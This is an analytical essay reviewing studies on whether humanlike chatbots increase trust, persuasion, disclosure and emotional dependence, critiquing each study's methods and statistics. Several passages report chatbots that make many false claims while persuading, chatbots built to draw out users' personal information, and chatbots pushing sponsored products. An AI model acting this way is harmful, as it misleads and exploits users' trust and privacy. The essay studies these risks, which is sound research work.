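People who used the most humanlike version of the chatbot did write more than people who used the plainest one. The difference in the number of messages was 0.25 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen user of the most humanlike version would send more messages than a randomly chosen user of the plainest about 57% of the time. The paper's text gives this figure for the number of messages, but the accompanying chart shows their length. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, which may have encouraged people to do the same.

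To measure trust, the researchers used an investment game with real money. Each participant received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could return any number of them. If a participant sent 60, the chatbot received 180. The participant then finished with 130 points if the chatbot returned half, or 40 if it returned nothing.

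The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.20 in either direction. This is much stronger evidence against an effect than a small study's failure to find one.

But the game is an odd test of whether people take advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so even people who found it charming had a good reason to send little. Participants also had to judge whether the chatbot would treat them fairly, whereas Ruth has to judge whether Milo is right about the law. Stated trust is more relevant, because one question was whether the chatbot's information was correct. That trust didn't rise significantly across the whole sample either.

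The results differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised people's stated trust in the chatbot, their wish to use it again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, a humanlike presentation without the warmer conversation lowered all three. The researchers conclude that the risks of humanlike design depend on culture.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. The country results also compare the plainest chatbot with three versions that were more humanlike, on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the design made no difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the country results as exploratory. The contrast between Brazil and Japan justifies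 a larger study in those countries, but it is too early to design different chatbots for them.

### Why earlier studies found more trust

Many earlier studies found that people trust humanlike machines more. In a 2014 driving study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) cited this study and two meta-analyses of research on robots (Hancock et al., 2011; Roesler et al., 2021) as support for a positive link between humanlikeness and trust, then tested whether the link extends to language models.

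The study's 2,165 American participants asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same information, but some only read the answers while others also heard a computer-generated voice. The system introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

Adding the voice made the system seem more humanlike and its answers seem more accurate. But the increase in perceived humanlikeness was small, about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25, if the researchers used the standard coding for their model. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer. It also made no overall difference to how likely people were to say they would check the answers elsewhere, which was the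 question closest to reliance.

The word "I" had no overall effect on how humanlike the system seemed. It made medication information seem more accurate and career information less accurate. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also report an effect of voice and no general effect of "I" among 1,530 Americans. People aged 18 to 26 rated both humanlikeness and accuracy lower than older generations did, but the voice affected all generations in much the same way.

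In the 2024 data, people who found the system more humanlike also rated it as much more trustworthy. But one of the five items in the anthropomorphism score was competence, so anyone who thought the system was competent would give it a higher anthropomorphism score and would naturally trust it more. The correlation may therefore come entirely from competence.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and, independently, competence. In this part of the study, 58 people, mostly students, tried every combination and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

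| Change from lowest to highest level | How humanlike it seemed | How much people trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more like a person, but it raised trust only about a quarter as much as competence did. This fits the finding that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent. It may also explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no increase in trust, since their humanlike chatbot seemed no more competent than the plain one.

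It may also explain some of the earlier positive results. A name and a voice may have made a car or a simple robot seem more advanced. People now know that chatbots can write fluently, so a name and an emoji give them little new evidence of what a chatbot can do. No study here tests this explanation directly, and Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings, which may not match what people would do.

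The low stakes may also have affected the results, since nobody in these studies could lose more than a small bonus. A person with no strong opinion about the population of Colombia has little reason to think hard about whether to believe ChatGPT, so a superficial cue could have more influence than it would on a serious decision. But a lonely or frightened person making a serious decision might find a reassuring voice especially hard to ignore, so higher stakes could either weaken or strengthen the influence of such cues.

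### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have to include wrong advice to detect over-reliance, then see whether people reject it. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Shaw and Nave in which accurate AI advice improved people's performance and faulty advice made it worse than having no AI at all. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether humanlike cues contributed to this.

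Wrong advice can do a lot of harm even when nobody has tried to make a system seem humanlike. In the trivia experiment by Chen and colleagues, people answered about 67% of questions correctly when the model was right and 25% when it was wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have produced 50%. Even the video that presented language models as companions didn't significantly change how often people accepted the model's answers.

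Some evidence suggests that a warm style can increase agreement with wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half its suggestions were wrong. Some people saw neutral replies, while others saw the same information with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly offer to continue the conversation. Everyone could search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

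People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The published coefficient of 0.72 means that someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to reliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers.

But warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with correct answers. The coefficient was 0.66, which would raise an even chance of agreement to about 66%. The effect on wrong answers is statistically significant (p = 0.030) and the effect on correct answers narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), but the two effects are far too close to show that warmth affects wrong answers more. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. If so, the effect of warmth on people's accuracy would depend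 on how often the chatbot is right. A warm chatbot that was right 95% of the time might lead people to more correct answers than a neutral one, while also making them more likely to accept its mistakes.

Warmth also didn't significantly reduce how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The researchers measured how warm the chatbot seemed but not whether people believed it had a mind. The experiment therefore shows that a humanlike style had an effect, but not whether anthropomorphism caused it.

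The same team found no such effect on a different kind of decision. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about an invented city's plan for a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts in either a warm or a neutral tone, and participants decided again. Most of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it in both groups, and warmth made no detectable difference to their decisions.

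This shows how readily people can give up expert advice after talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. The researchers wrote both sides' arguments as opinions and gave the problem no correct answer. No group read the counterarguments without a chatbot, so the arguments themselves may have changed people's minds. The city was also fictional, so participants couldn't suffer from a flood or from cuts to other services.

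*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides limited evidence on whether people rely more on a chatbot when they believe it is human. Participants discussed questions with an adviser that was either a language model or a person. The model persuaded eight of the nine people who thought it was human, compared with 69% of those who recognised it as AI. With only nine people in one group, this difference could easily be due to chance. A record of helpful answers did make the language model more persuasive, but it had no such effect for human advisers. People may therefore be especially likely to accept a chatbot's mistakes after it has been right several times.

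People could avoid many of these mistakes by checking answers, and they may check more when the stakes are higher. In the 2024 experiment on voice, participants said they would be more likely to check information about health and medication than about travel or careers. *The Decision to Verify* recorded what people did, and found that checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference. The questions were all trivia, so the experiment can't show whether those 63 people would look up a drug dose.

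## Does seeing a chatbot as humanlike make people easier to persuade?

Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade Ruth to support a cap on rents. She might change her mind because it gives her facts she didn't know, in which case a stranger with the same facts would persuade her just as well. Or she might change her mind because the facts come from a chatbot she thinks understands her and wants the best for her. Seeing a mind in a chatbot should affect persuasion mainly when people respond to the source like this, and much less when they respond to the argument.

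So far, there is much better evidence that chatbots persuade people through their arguments than through their humanlike qualities. Some researchers still expect those qualities to matter a great deal. In the University of Sydney's *With AI we've created super communicators* (2025), Kai Riemer argues that chatbots that match a person's style and tone are increasingly hard to resist, an appeal he and his colleagues call "anthropomorphic seduction".

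### The power of facts, true or not

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position. The study covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Averaged across its versions, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes to the model added to this effect.

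| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict what changes minds (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

In relative terms, extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and the instruction to use facts by 27%. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves. Many of those claims were false. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

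One of the less successful instructions was to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal stories. It worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive. This is some evidence against rapport as a way to change minds, although nine minutes is a short time to build it. The 44% figure also doesn't rule out an effect of anthropomorphism. It compares versions of the chatbot, each averaged over many people, so it can't explain why one person was persuaded and another who heard similar arguments was not.

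A later experiment made a chatbot seem more human but also made it less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, and moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then made some of the models write as the debaters had, sending about 55 words after a pause of a minute and a half instead of their usual nearly 300 words at once.

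Participants rated the slower models 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but these models changed opinions by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted ones, and by no more than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The slower models made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Seeming more human may have made them slightly more persuasive, but not nearly enough to make up for having fewer claims. Participants also felt less understood by the slower models and enjoyed talking to them less.

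Facts may matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to a chatbot that asked them to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Concentrating on facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points), although it was among the best for changing attitudes. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. This shows that more than information affects whether people sign. But the other strategies, such as stirring emotion or helping people plan when to act, were also things the chatbot wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that a bond with the chatbot made people more likely to sign.

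### When people think they are talking to a person

Researchers can test how much a message's source affects its persuasiveness by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

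The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points from the human label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that people are often more sceptical of messages labelled as AI-written. But in some of the studies it covers, people judged how persuasive a message was, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such judgments may not match how much the message changes their views.

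Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion because believers have reasons to distrust anyone who corrects them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot lost about 20% of their confidence in it, and the effect lasted at least two months. One explanation was that people will accept corrections from a neutral machine that they would resist from a person.

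*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds. The researchers told half the participants that they were talking to an AI and the other half that it was an "expert". Independently of that label, they had the model write in either a neutral tone or a conversational, humanlike one. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

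The evidence for "no difference" is fairly strong. The data were about 518,000 times more likely under a statistical model that ignored label and tone than under one that included them. That comparison drops six terms at once, so the figure amounts to a factor of about nine per term. One weakness is that not everyone who was told they were talking to an "expert" believed it was a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change didn't differ significantly between those who thought they had talked to a human and those who suspected an AI.

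The more recent *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found, contrary to the researchers' expectations, that a chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was human. Claude Sonnet 4 debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were debating an AI, and by 13 points when they thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

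Part of this gap may come from who remained in the analysis. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. People who see through a cover story may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, much closer to the 7 under the AI label. Participants also saw the supposedly human partner as more neutral, and those who saw it that way changed their minds more. However, according to Nautilus, a follow-up by Thomas Costello, one of Boissin's co-authors, did not support the idea that neutrality explains why AI persuades. The researchers in that study told participants that the AI would try to win the argument.

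The source can matter when people have a reason to distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot was less persuasive to participants whom the researchers had led to see it as politically biased. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the null result on labels "does not mean that source effects never matter".

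### Why a label is a poor test of anthropomorphism

These studies show that people don't need to think a chatbot is human for it to change their minds. They don't show what happens when someone knows a chatbot is software but still sees a mind in it, as Ruth does. One person in the "AI" group might regard the chatbot as a search engine and another might regard it as a thoughtful friend, but comparing groups by label would average their responses together.

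Even if believing that a chatbot is a real person adds little to its persuasiveness, Ruth's vaguer sense that Milo has a mind could add more. People have no special reason to believe a human stranger. Participants who see a "human" label learn that their partner has a mind, but they get no reason to think that it knows or cares about them. Labels may matter more for closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI built more closeness than humans did only when people thought the AI was human.

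Labeling a chatbot as a bot can have little effect on whether people think it is human. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), 790 people talked to a scripted chatbot that asked them to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. The chatbot was named either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". About a third of participants thought they were talking to a human, whichever name they saw, and those who thought so were more likely to donate. If the published coefficient of 0.44 compares people who held this belief with people who didn't, it would raise a 50% chance of donating to about 61%. But the experiment didn't assign this belief, and a smooth conversation might have made participants both more likely to think Jessie was human and more likely to donate.

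### Direct tests

Few studies test whether people who see more of a mind in a chatbot are more easily persuaded by it. Ballot and colleagues did so for the 185 participants who knew they were debating an AI. Participants rated statements such as "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way." The correlation between these ratings and belief change was 0.02. The true correlation probably lies between about −0.13 and 0.16, so a strong link is unlikely in this setting. However, the statements covered intention and choice, but not whether the AI could feel or cared about the user. Participants also rated them after the AI had spent three rounds arguing against something they believed.

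Studies of warmth and trust come closer to what Ruth feels about Milo. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people discussed a charity with one of eight chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and emotional style. People who found the chatbot more trustworthy and competent were more likely to donate. But the pessimistic chatbots seemed less trustworthy and competent than the optimistic ones, and people who talked to them tended, if anything, to give more. The correlation between trust and donating therefore doesn't show that making a chatbot seem more trustworthy would increase donations.

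In the flood-barrier experiment, where an assistant argued against expert advice in a warm or neutral tone, Yazan and colleagues also tested whether warmth affected persuasion by changing people's trust in the assistant. They found no sign that it did, because warmth changed neither people's emotional trust in the assistant nor their trust in its competence. In their statistical model, people who trusted its competence more were more persuaded, while people with more emotional trust were *less* persuaded. Similarly, in the population quiz, people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it could feel.

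People don't seem to need to like a chatbot to be persuaded by it, either. In the 53-person study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments even though they did not like it significantly more than a control chatbot. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes research by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people preferred humanlike agents but were more likely to comply with robotic-sounding ones.

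These results are all evidence against a simple link between humanlike qualities and persuasion, but most of them concern tone, trust or liking rather than anthropomorphism itself. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), researchers tried to vary anthropomorphism directly by giving a chatbot a more personal identity, but this did not significantly change whether people consciously thought of it as humanlike.

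### Private information and purchases

Persuading someone to confide differs from changing their opinion because it may not require an argument. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues warn that emotional connections to humanlike AI could put users' privacy at risk. Chatbots can draw out personal details. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers built chatbots to collect such details and later compared them with an ordinary form, on which only 12 of 50 people (24%) gave personal information.

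One of the chatbots built rapport by responding socially and sharing in return, and 40 of 43 people (93%) disclosed something to it. Another appealed to the benefits for the user, and 39 of 40 (97.5%) disclosed something. So the chatbot that built rapport was no better at getting people to disclose than the one that gave a practical reason. Much of the difference between the chatbots and the form may come from conversation itself, since a chatbot can ask again when someone skips a question.

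Some experimental evidence suggests that people are readier to confide in a chatbot that seeks a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots that either invited a bond, for example by expressing feelings and personal interest, or avoided one. After talking to them every weekday for four weeks, people with the relationship-seeking chatbots scored about 2.5 points higher out of 100 on comfort with sharing personal information. That difference is small, and it doesn't measure what people actually revealed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a result in the same direction, but from only 22 people.

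*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports the closest experiment on purchases. Participants chose a real eBook, some of them with a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. The researchers varied how hard the chatbot pushed and whether it disclosed the sponsorship, but did not test whether being more humanlike made it more persuasive.

### From a stranger to a confidant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had just met the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this about their contest between AI and human persuaders, noting that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Arguments explain most of a stranger's influence, as we would expect, because a stranger has little else to offer. Ruth has told Milo about her landlord, her money worries and her quarrel with her brother. If she thinks Milo cares what happens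 to her, she may give its opinion on rents more weight than any participant gave an unfamiliar chatbot's.

The small effect of personalization in the largest study may not apply to her either. The models in that study had, at most, a participant's opinion on the issue, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. Milo could use months of conversations with her to work out which argument she would find hardest to dismiss.

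What people confide also changes over time. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss politics. In the first week, the emotional group scored 4.2 points higher on comfort with sharing personal information, and by the fourth week the gap was 9.3 points. The gap in reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points. An experiment that ends after one political conversation could not detect this growth. The growth need not mean that people had become easier to persuade, because personal problems give them more occasion to ask for advice than policy debates do.

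Familiarity might also protect people, since Ruth will probably catch Milo making mistakes over several months. A companion that tends to agree with her may seldom challenge her views. It could instead strengthen opinions she already holds, which a study that only measures whether people change their minds would not detect.

The influence of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Ruth talks to Milo most evenings, so in ten months Milo would have had at least 150 more chances to bring up the rent cap.

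## Are users who see a chatbot as humanlike more dependent on it?

In surveys, people who see their chatbot as more humanlike also report more dependence on it, though the cause of this association is much less clear. The association is far stronger than those between anthropomorphism and advice-taking or persuasion.

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China between February and April 2026. Most used companion apps such as Maoxiang, Xingye and Replika. A third used them mainly for role play or as a virtual romantic partner, and another third used them mainly for psychological support or as a confidant.

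Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Six statements were about how humanlike the companion was, including whether it looked like a real person and whether it understood their emotions. Another six measured what the researchers call problematic emotional dependence. Three of these were about control, such as having tried and failed to cut down, and three were about the relationship, such as increasingly needing the companion in order to stay emotionally stable. The researchers set no cut-off for dependence, so the survey can't show how many of the 666 participants had a problem.

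People who saw the companion as more humanlike tended to be more dependent on it, with a correlation of 0.56. If both measures follow bell curves, about 69 of every 100 people in the upper half for anthropomorphism would also be in the upper half for dependence, compared with 31 of every 100 people in the lower half for anthropomorphism.

Six more statements measured whether conversations with the companion met people's basic psychological needs to feel free to be themselves, connected and capable. People who saw the companion as more humanlike also reported greater satisfaction of these needs, with a correlation of 0.57. Anthropomorphism was therefore as closely linked to a good experience as to dependence. This fits the 21-day Replika trial, in which people who saw more of a mind in the chatbot were more likely to call it helpful.

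Liu and colleagues then put all these measures into one statistical model. Among people with similar need satisfaction and loneliness, those who scored one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism scored 0.385 standard deviations higher on dependence. The corresponding figure for need satisfaction was 0.317. The researchers had proposed that a humanlike companion meets people's needs and then becomes hard to give up. In their model, need satisfaction accounts for about a third of the association between anthropomorphism and dependence (0.180 out of 0.565). The data fit that explanation, but they would fit several others equally well because everyone answered all the questions at once.

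The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that loneliness amplifies the risk, is weak. In the full sample, need satisfaction was more closely tied to dependence among lonelier people (a coefficient of 0.41) than among less lonely people (0.23). The interaction term, which measures how much loneliness changes that tie, was 0.086. It fell to 0.057 and was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues looked only at the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion platforms. Among the 83 people who used another product, it was 0.373. The full-sample result therefore depends heavily on a small group using products that the paper doesn't name. A modest effect among users of companion apps is still possible, and the researchers say the finding needs replication. Loneliness alone was almost unrelated to dependence after they accounted for the other measures (0.016).

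### People who worry about rejection

People who fear being abandoned may find a chatbot especially appealing because it is always there, and it might appeal even more if they believe that somebody is there. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on 504 Chinese chatbot users, whose average age was 22.5. They completed questionnaires about attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the chatbot, problematic use and anthropomorphic tendency. The anthropomorphic tendency questionnaire included the item "I think AI is alive", so it measured something closer to a belief about AI than to the general tendency that the IDAQ measures.

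People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, and the link was stronger among those with a higher tendency to anthropomorphize (interaction term 0.158). All three were measured on scales from 1 to 5. The published figures imply that each extra point of attachment anxiety went with about 0.42 points more problematic use among people one standard deviation above average on anthropomorphic tendency, but only 0.10 points more among people one standard deviation below average.

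Heng and Zhang conclude that anxious people are likely to become addicted only if they have a high anthropomorphic tendency. They base this on a second model, which compares people who are equally attached to the chatbot. In that model, the interaction shrinks to 0.081, and the link between anxiety and problematic use disappears for people low in anthropomorphic tendency. But the researchers also propose that anxiety leads to problematic use partly through attachment. If so, comparing equally attached people removes part of the effect they want to explain. In the first model, the link appears to be weaker but still present for people who don't see AI as humanlike.

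The weaker link between anxiety and problematic use among people with a low anthropomorphic tendency may partly reflect the limits of the scale. The average score for problematic use was only 2.1, where the minimum is 1, and these people would typically have scored about 1.6. Scores that low have little room to fall, so differences in anxiety can't show up as fully as they can among people with higher scores. This can produce an interaction even if anxiety affects everyone equally.

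Hu, Mao and Kim (2023) had already examined a similar question with 516 users in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*. They linked social anxiety to problematic use through loneliness and rumination, and tested whether the pattern changed with how much of a mind people perceived in the chatbot. Yan cites this survey as an example of mind perception acting as a moderator. Heng and Zhang used its questionnaire on problematic use, so the two surveys would share any faults in that measure.

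Liu and colleagues also included attachment anxiety in their survey, but they didn't repeat Heng and Zhang's test. They found that anxiety strengthened the link between *need satisfaction* and dependence (an interaction of 0.084). The correlation between attachment anxiety and seeing AI as humanlike also differed between the surveys. It was 0.48 in Heng and Zhang's, while Liu and colleagues estimated it at 0.14. The surveys used different questions and samples, and either difference could explain the gap.

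### When two questionnaires ask the same thing

Liu and colleagues' measure of dependence included the statement that the companion "really understands me as a person". Their measure of anthropomorphism included statements that the companion understands the subtle meanings in what the user says, understands her emotions, and seems to truly care about her. Anyone who feels understood by a chatbot will therefore score higher on both measures, even if she could easily stop using it.

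An invented example shows how much it can matter when two scores share a question. Four people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The anthropomorphism score adds their answers on "talks like a person" and "understands me", and the dependence score adds their answers on "can't cut down" and "understands me".

| | Talks like a person | Can't cut down | Understands me | Anthropomorphism score | Dependence score |
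|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

No two of the three questions are related. Of the two people who say the chatbot talks like a person, one can't cut down and the other can, and the same is true of the two who say it doesn't. The correlation between those two questions is zero, and the two total scores have a correlation of 0.50 only because both include the third question.

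A question that appears in both questionnaires inflates the correlation between them less as the questionnaires get longer. If each had six questions, with one shared and no other connection between them, the correlation would be about 0.17. A single shared question is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 0.56 correlation that Liu and colleagues found.

They tested how well their model predicted each answer on the dependence scale for people left out when fitting it. Compared with guessing the average, the model reduced the squared error by 28% for feeling understood and by 30% for having tried and failed to cut down. If shared wording were the main reason for the correlation, the model should have done much worse on cutting down, which has nothing to do with how human the companion seems.

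A habit of agreeing with everything doesn't explain the result either. Such people would also have agreed with the statements about attachment anxiety, but those answers were only weakly related to anthropomorphism. General fondness for the companion is a more plausible explanation, as it was in the Replika trial, because someone who adores the companion may agree with any strong statement about it.

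One result in the paper supports this suspicion. When the researchers treated the three statements about control and the three about the relationship as separate scales, the estimated correlation between what the two scales measured was 0.9998. The survey therefore could not distinguish people who felt close to their companion from people who had lost control of their use, even though someone can feel close to a companion without losing control. A correlation that near to 1 suggests that participants answered all six statements according to one overall feeling about the companion.

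The same concern applies more strongly to Heng and Zhang's survey, where emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80. Attachment anxiety also correlated at nearly 0.5 with every other measure, including anthropomorphic tendency, so a general habit of agreeing with survey items could have contributed as well.

### Which came first?

Even if people who see a mind in their companion chatbot do find it harder to stop using it, heavy use could be the cause of both. If Ruth talks to a chatbot called Milo every night, it accumulates details about her landlord, her brother and her bad knee, and its replies become more personal. She would then rate Milo as more humanlike than someone who opened the app twice would, because it behaves in a more humanlike way towards her. Her dependence might come from the habit of talking to it every night rather than from her beliefs about it.

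Dependence could also make people see a chatbot as more humanlike. Someone who has repeatedly failed to cut down might find it more comfortable to think she is staying with a friend who understands her than to think she can't stop using an app.

Frequent or emotional use isn't itself a sign of dependence. For example, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, after adjusting for health, household and other circumstances. The difference was larger among people with few friends and relatives to turn to. But among the 168 users, those who reported more emotional dependence were lonelier, even compared with others who used AI equally often and had similar social networks.

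Using companionship use as a proxy for dependence would have given the wrong direction for the association. The survey didn't measure how humanlike people found the chatbot, and it can't show whether dependence increases loneliness or results from it.

Where researchers recruit participants also matters. Liu and colleagues recruited through communities of companion chatbot users on the Chinese social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Members of such groups have usually kept using the product, and many enjoy discussing it. The sample therefore includes few people who found a companion lifeless and deleted it, or who became so distressed that they left.

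This could distort the correlation in either direction. Fans may learn from one another to describe their companions as people and themselves as addicted, which would strengthen the correlation. But some people may join because their companion seems alive and others because they can't stop using it, and a group that mixes the two would show a weaker correlation than the population it came from. We therefore can't assume that 0.56 is an upper limit or apply it to the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots for homework and emails.

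### Attachment, addiction or company?

Reviews of the research report the same association but don't clarify its cause. Dagnino and colleagues list anthropomorphizing among the correlates of emotional dependence, along with loneliness, anxious attachment and a perception that the AI is warm, reliable and available. But nearly all of the 37 studies they reviewed used surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half sampled students. Agreement between the studies doesn't remove these shared weaknesses. Yan also finds anthropomorphic tendency among the traits associated with dependence, again mainly in one-off surveys.

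Some psychologists doubt that the studies have shown dependence at all. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They applied the strict definition of attachment from research on close relationships, under which Ruth is attached to Milo only if she wants to stay close to it, turns to it when distressed, draws enough security from it to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. The reviewers judged addiction by criteria much like Yan's, based on loss of control and harm.

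The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the 12 studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot, but these figures don't show whether any of the students had lost control of their use.

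This conclusion concerns only what 12 studies had demonstrated, and studies that never test for addiction can't rule it out. The review covers work up to 2025 and includes physical robots and simple scripted chatbots as well as language models. The reviewers don't claim it is exhaustive, and they had to check the included studies again after losing the detailed records of their first search. The review is good evidence that researchers have used the words "attachment" and "addiction" too freely, but it provides little reassurance about the most heavily involved users of current companions.

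Other researchers find that the harms are already serious. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper by a team at Northeastern University London and King's College London that links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worsening mental health symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. The team also acknowledges possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. The paper draws on existing research, so its case can be no stronger than the surveys and individual reports it relies on.

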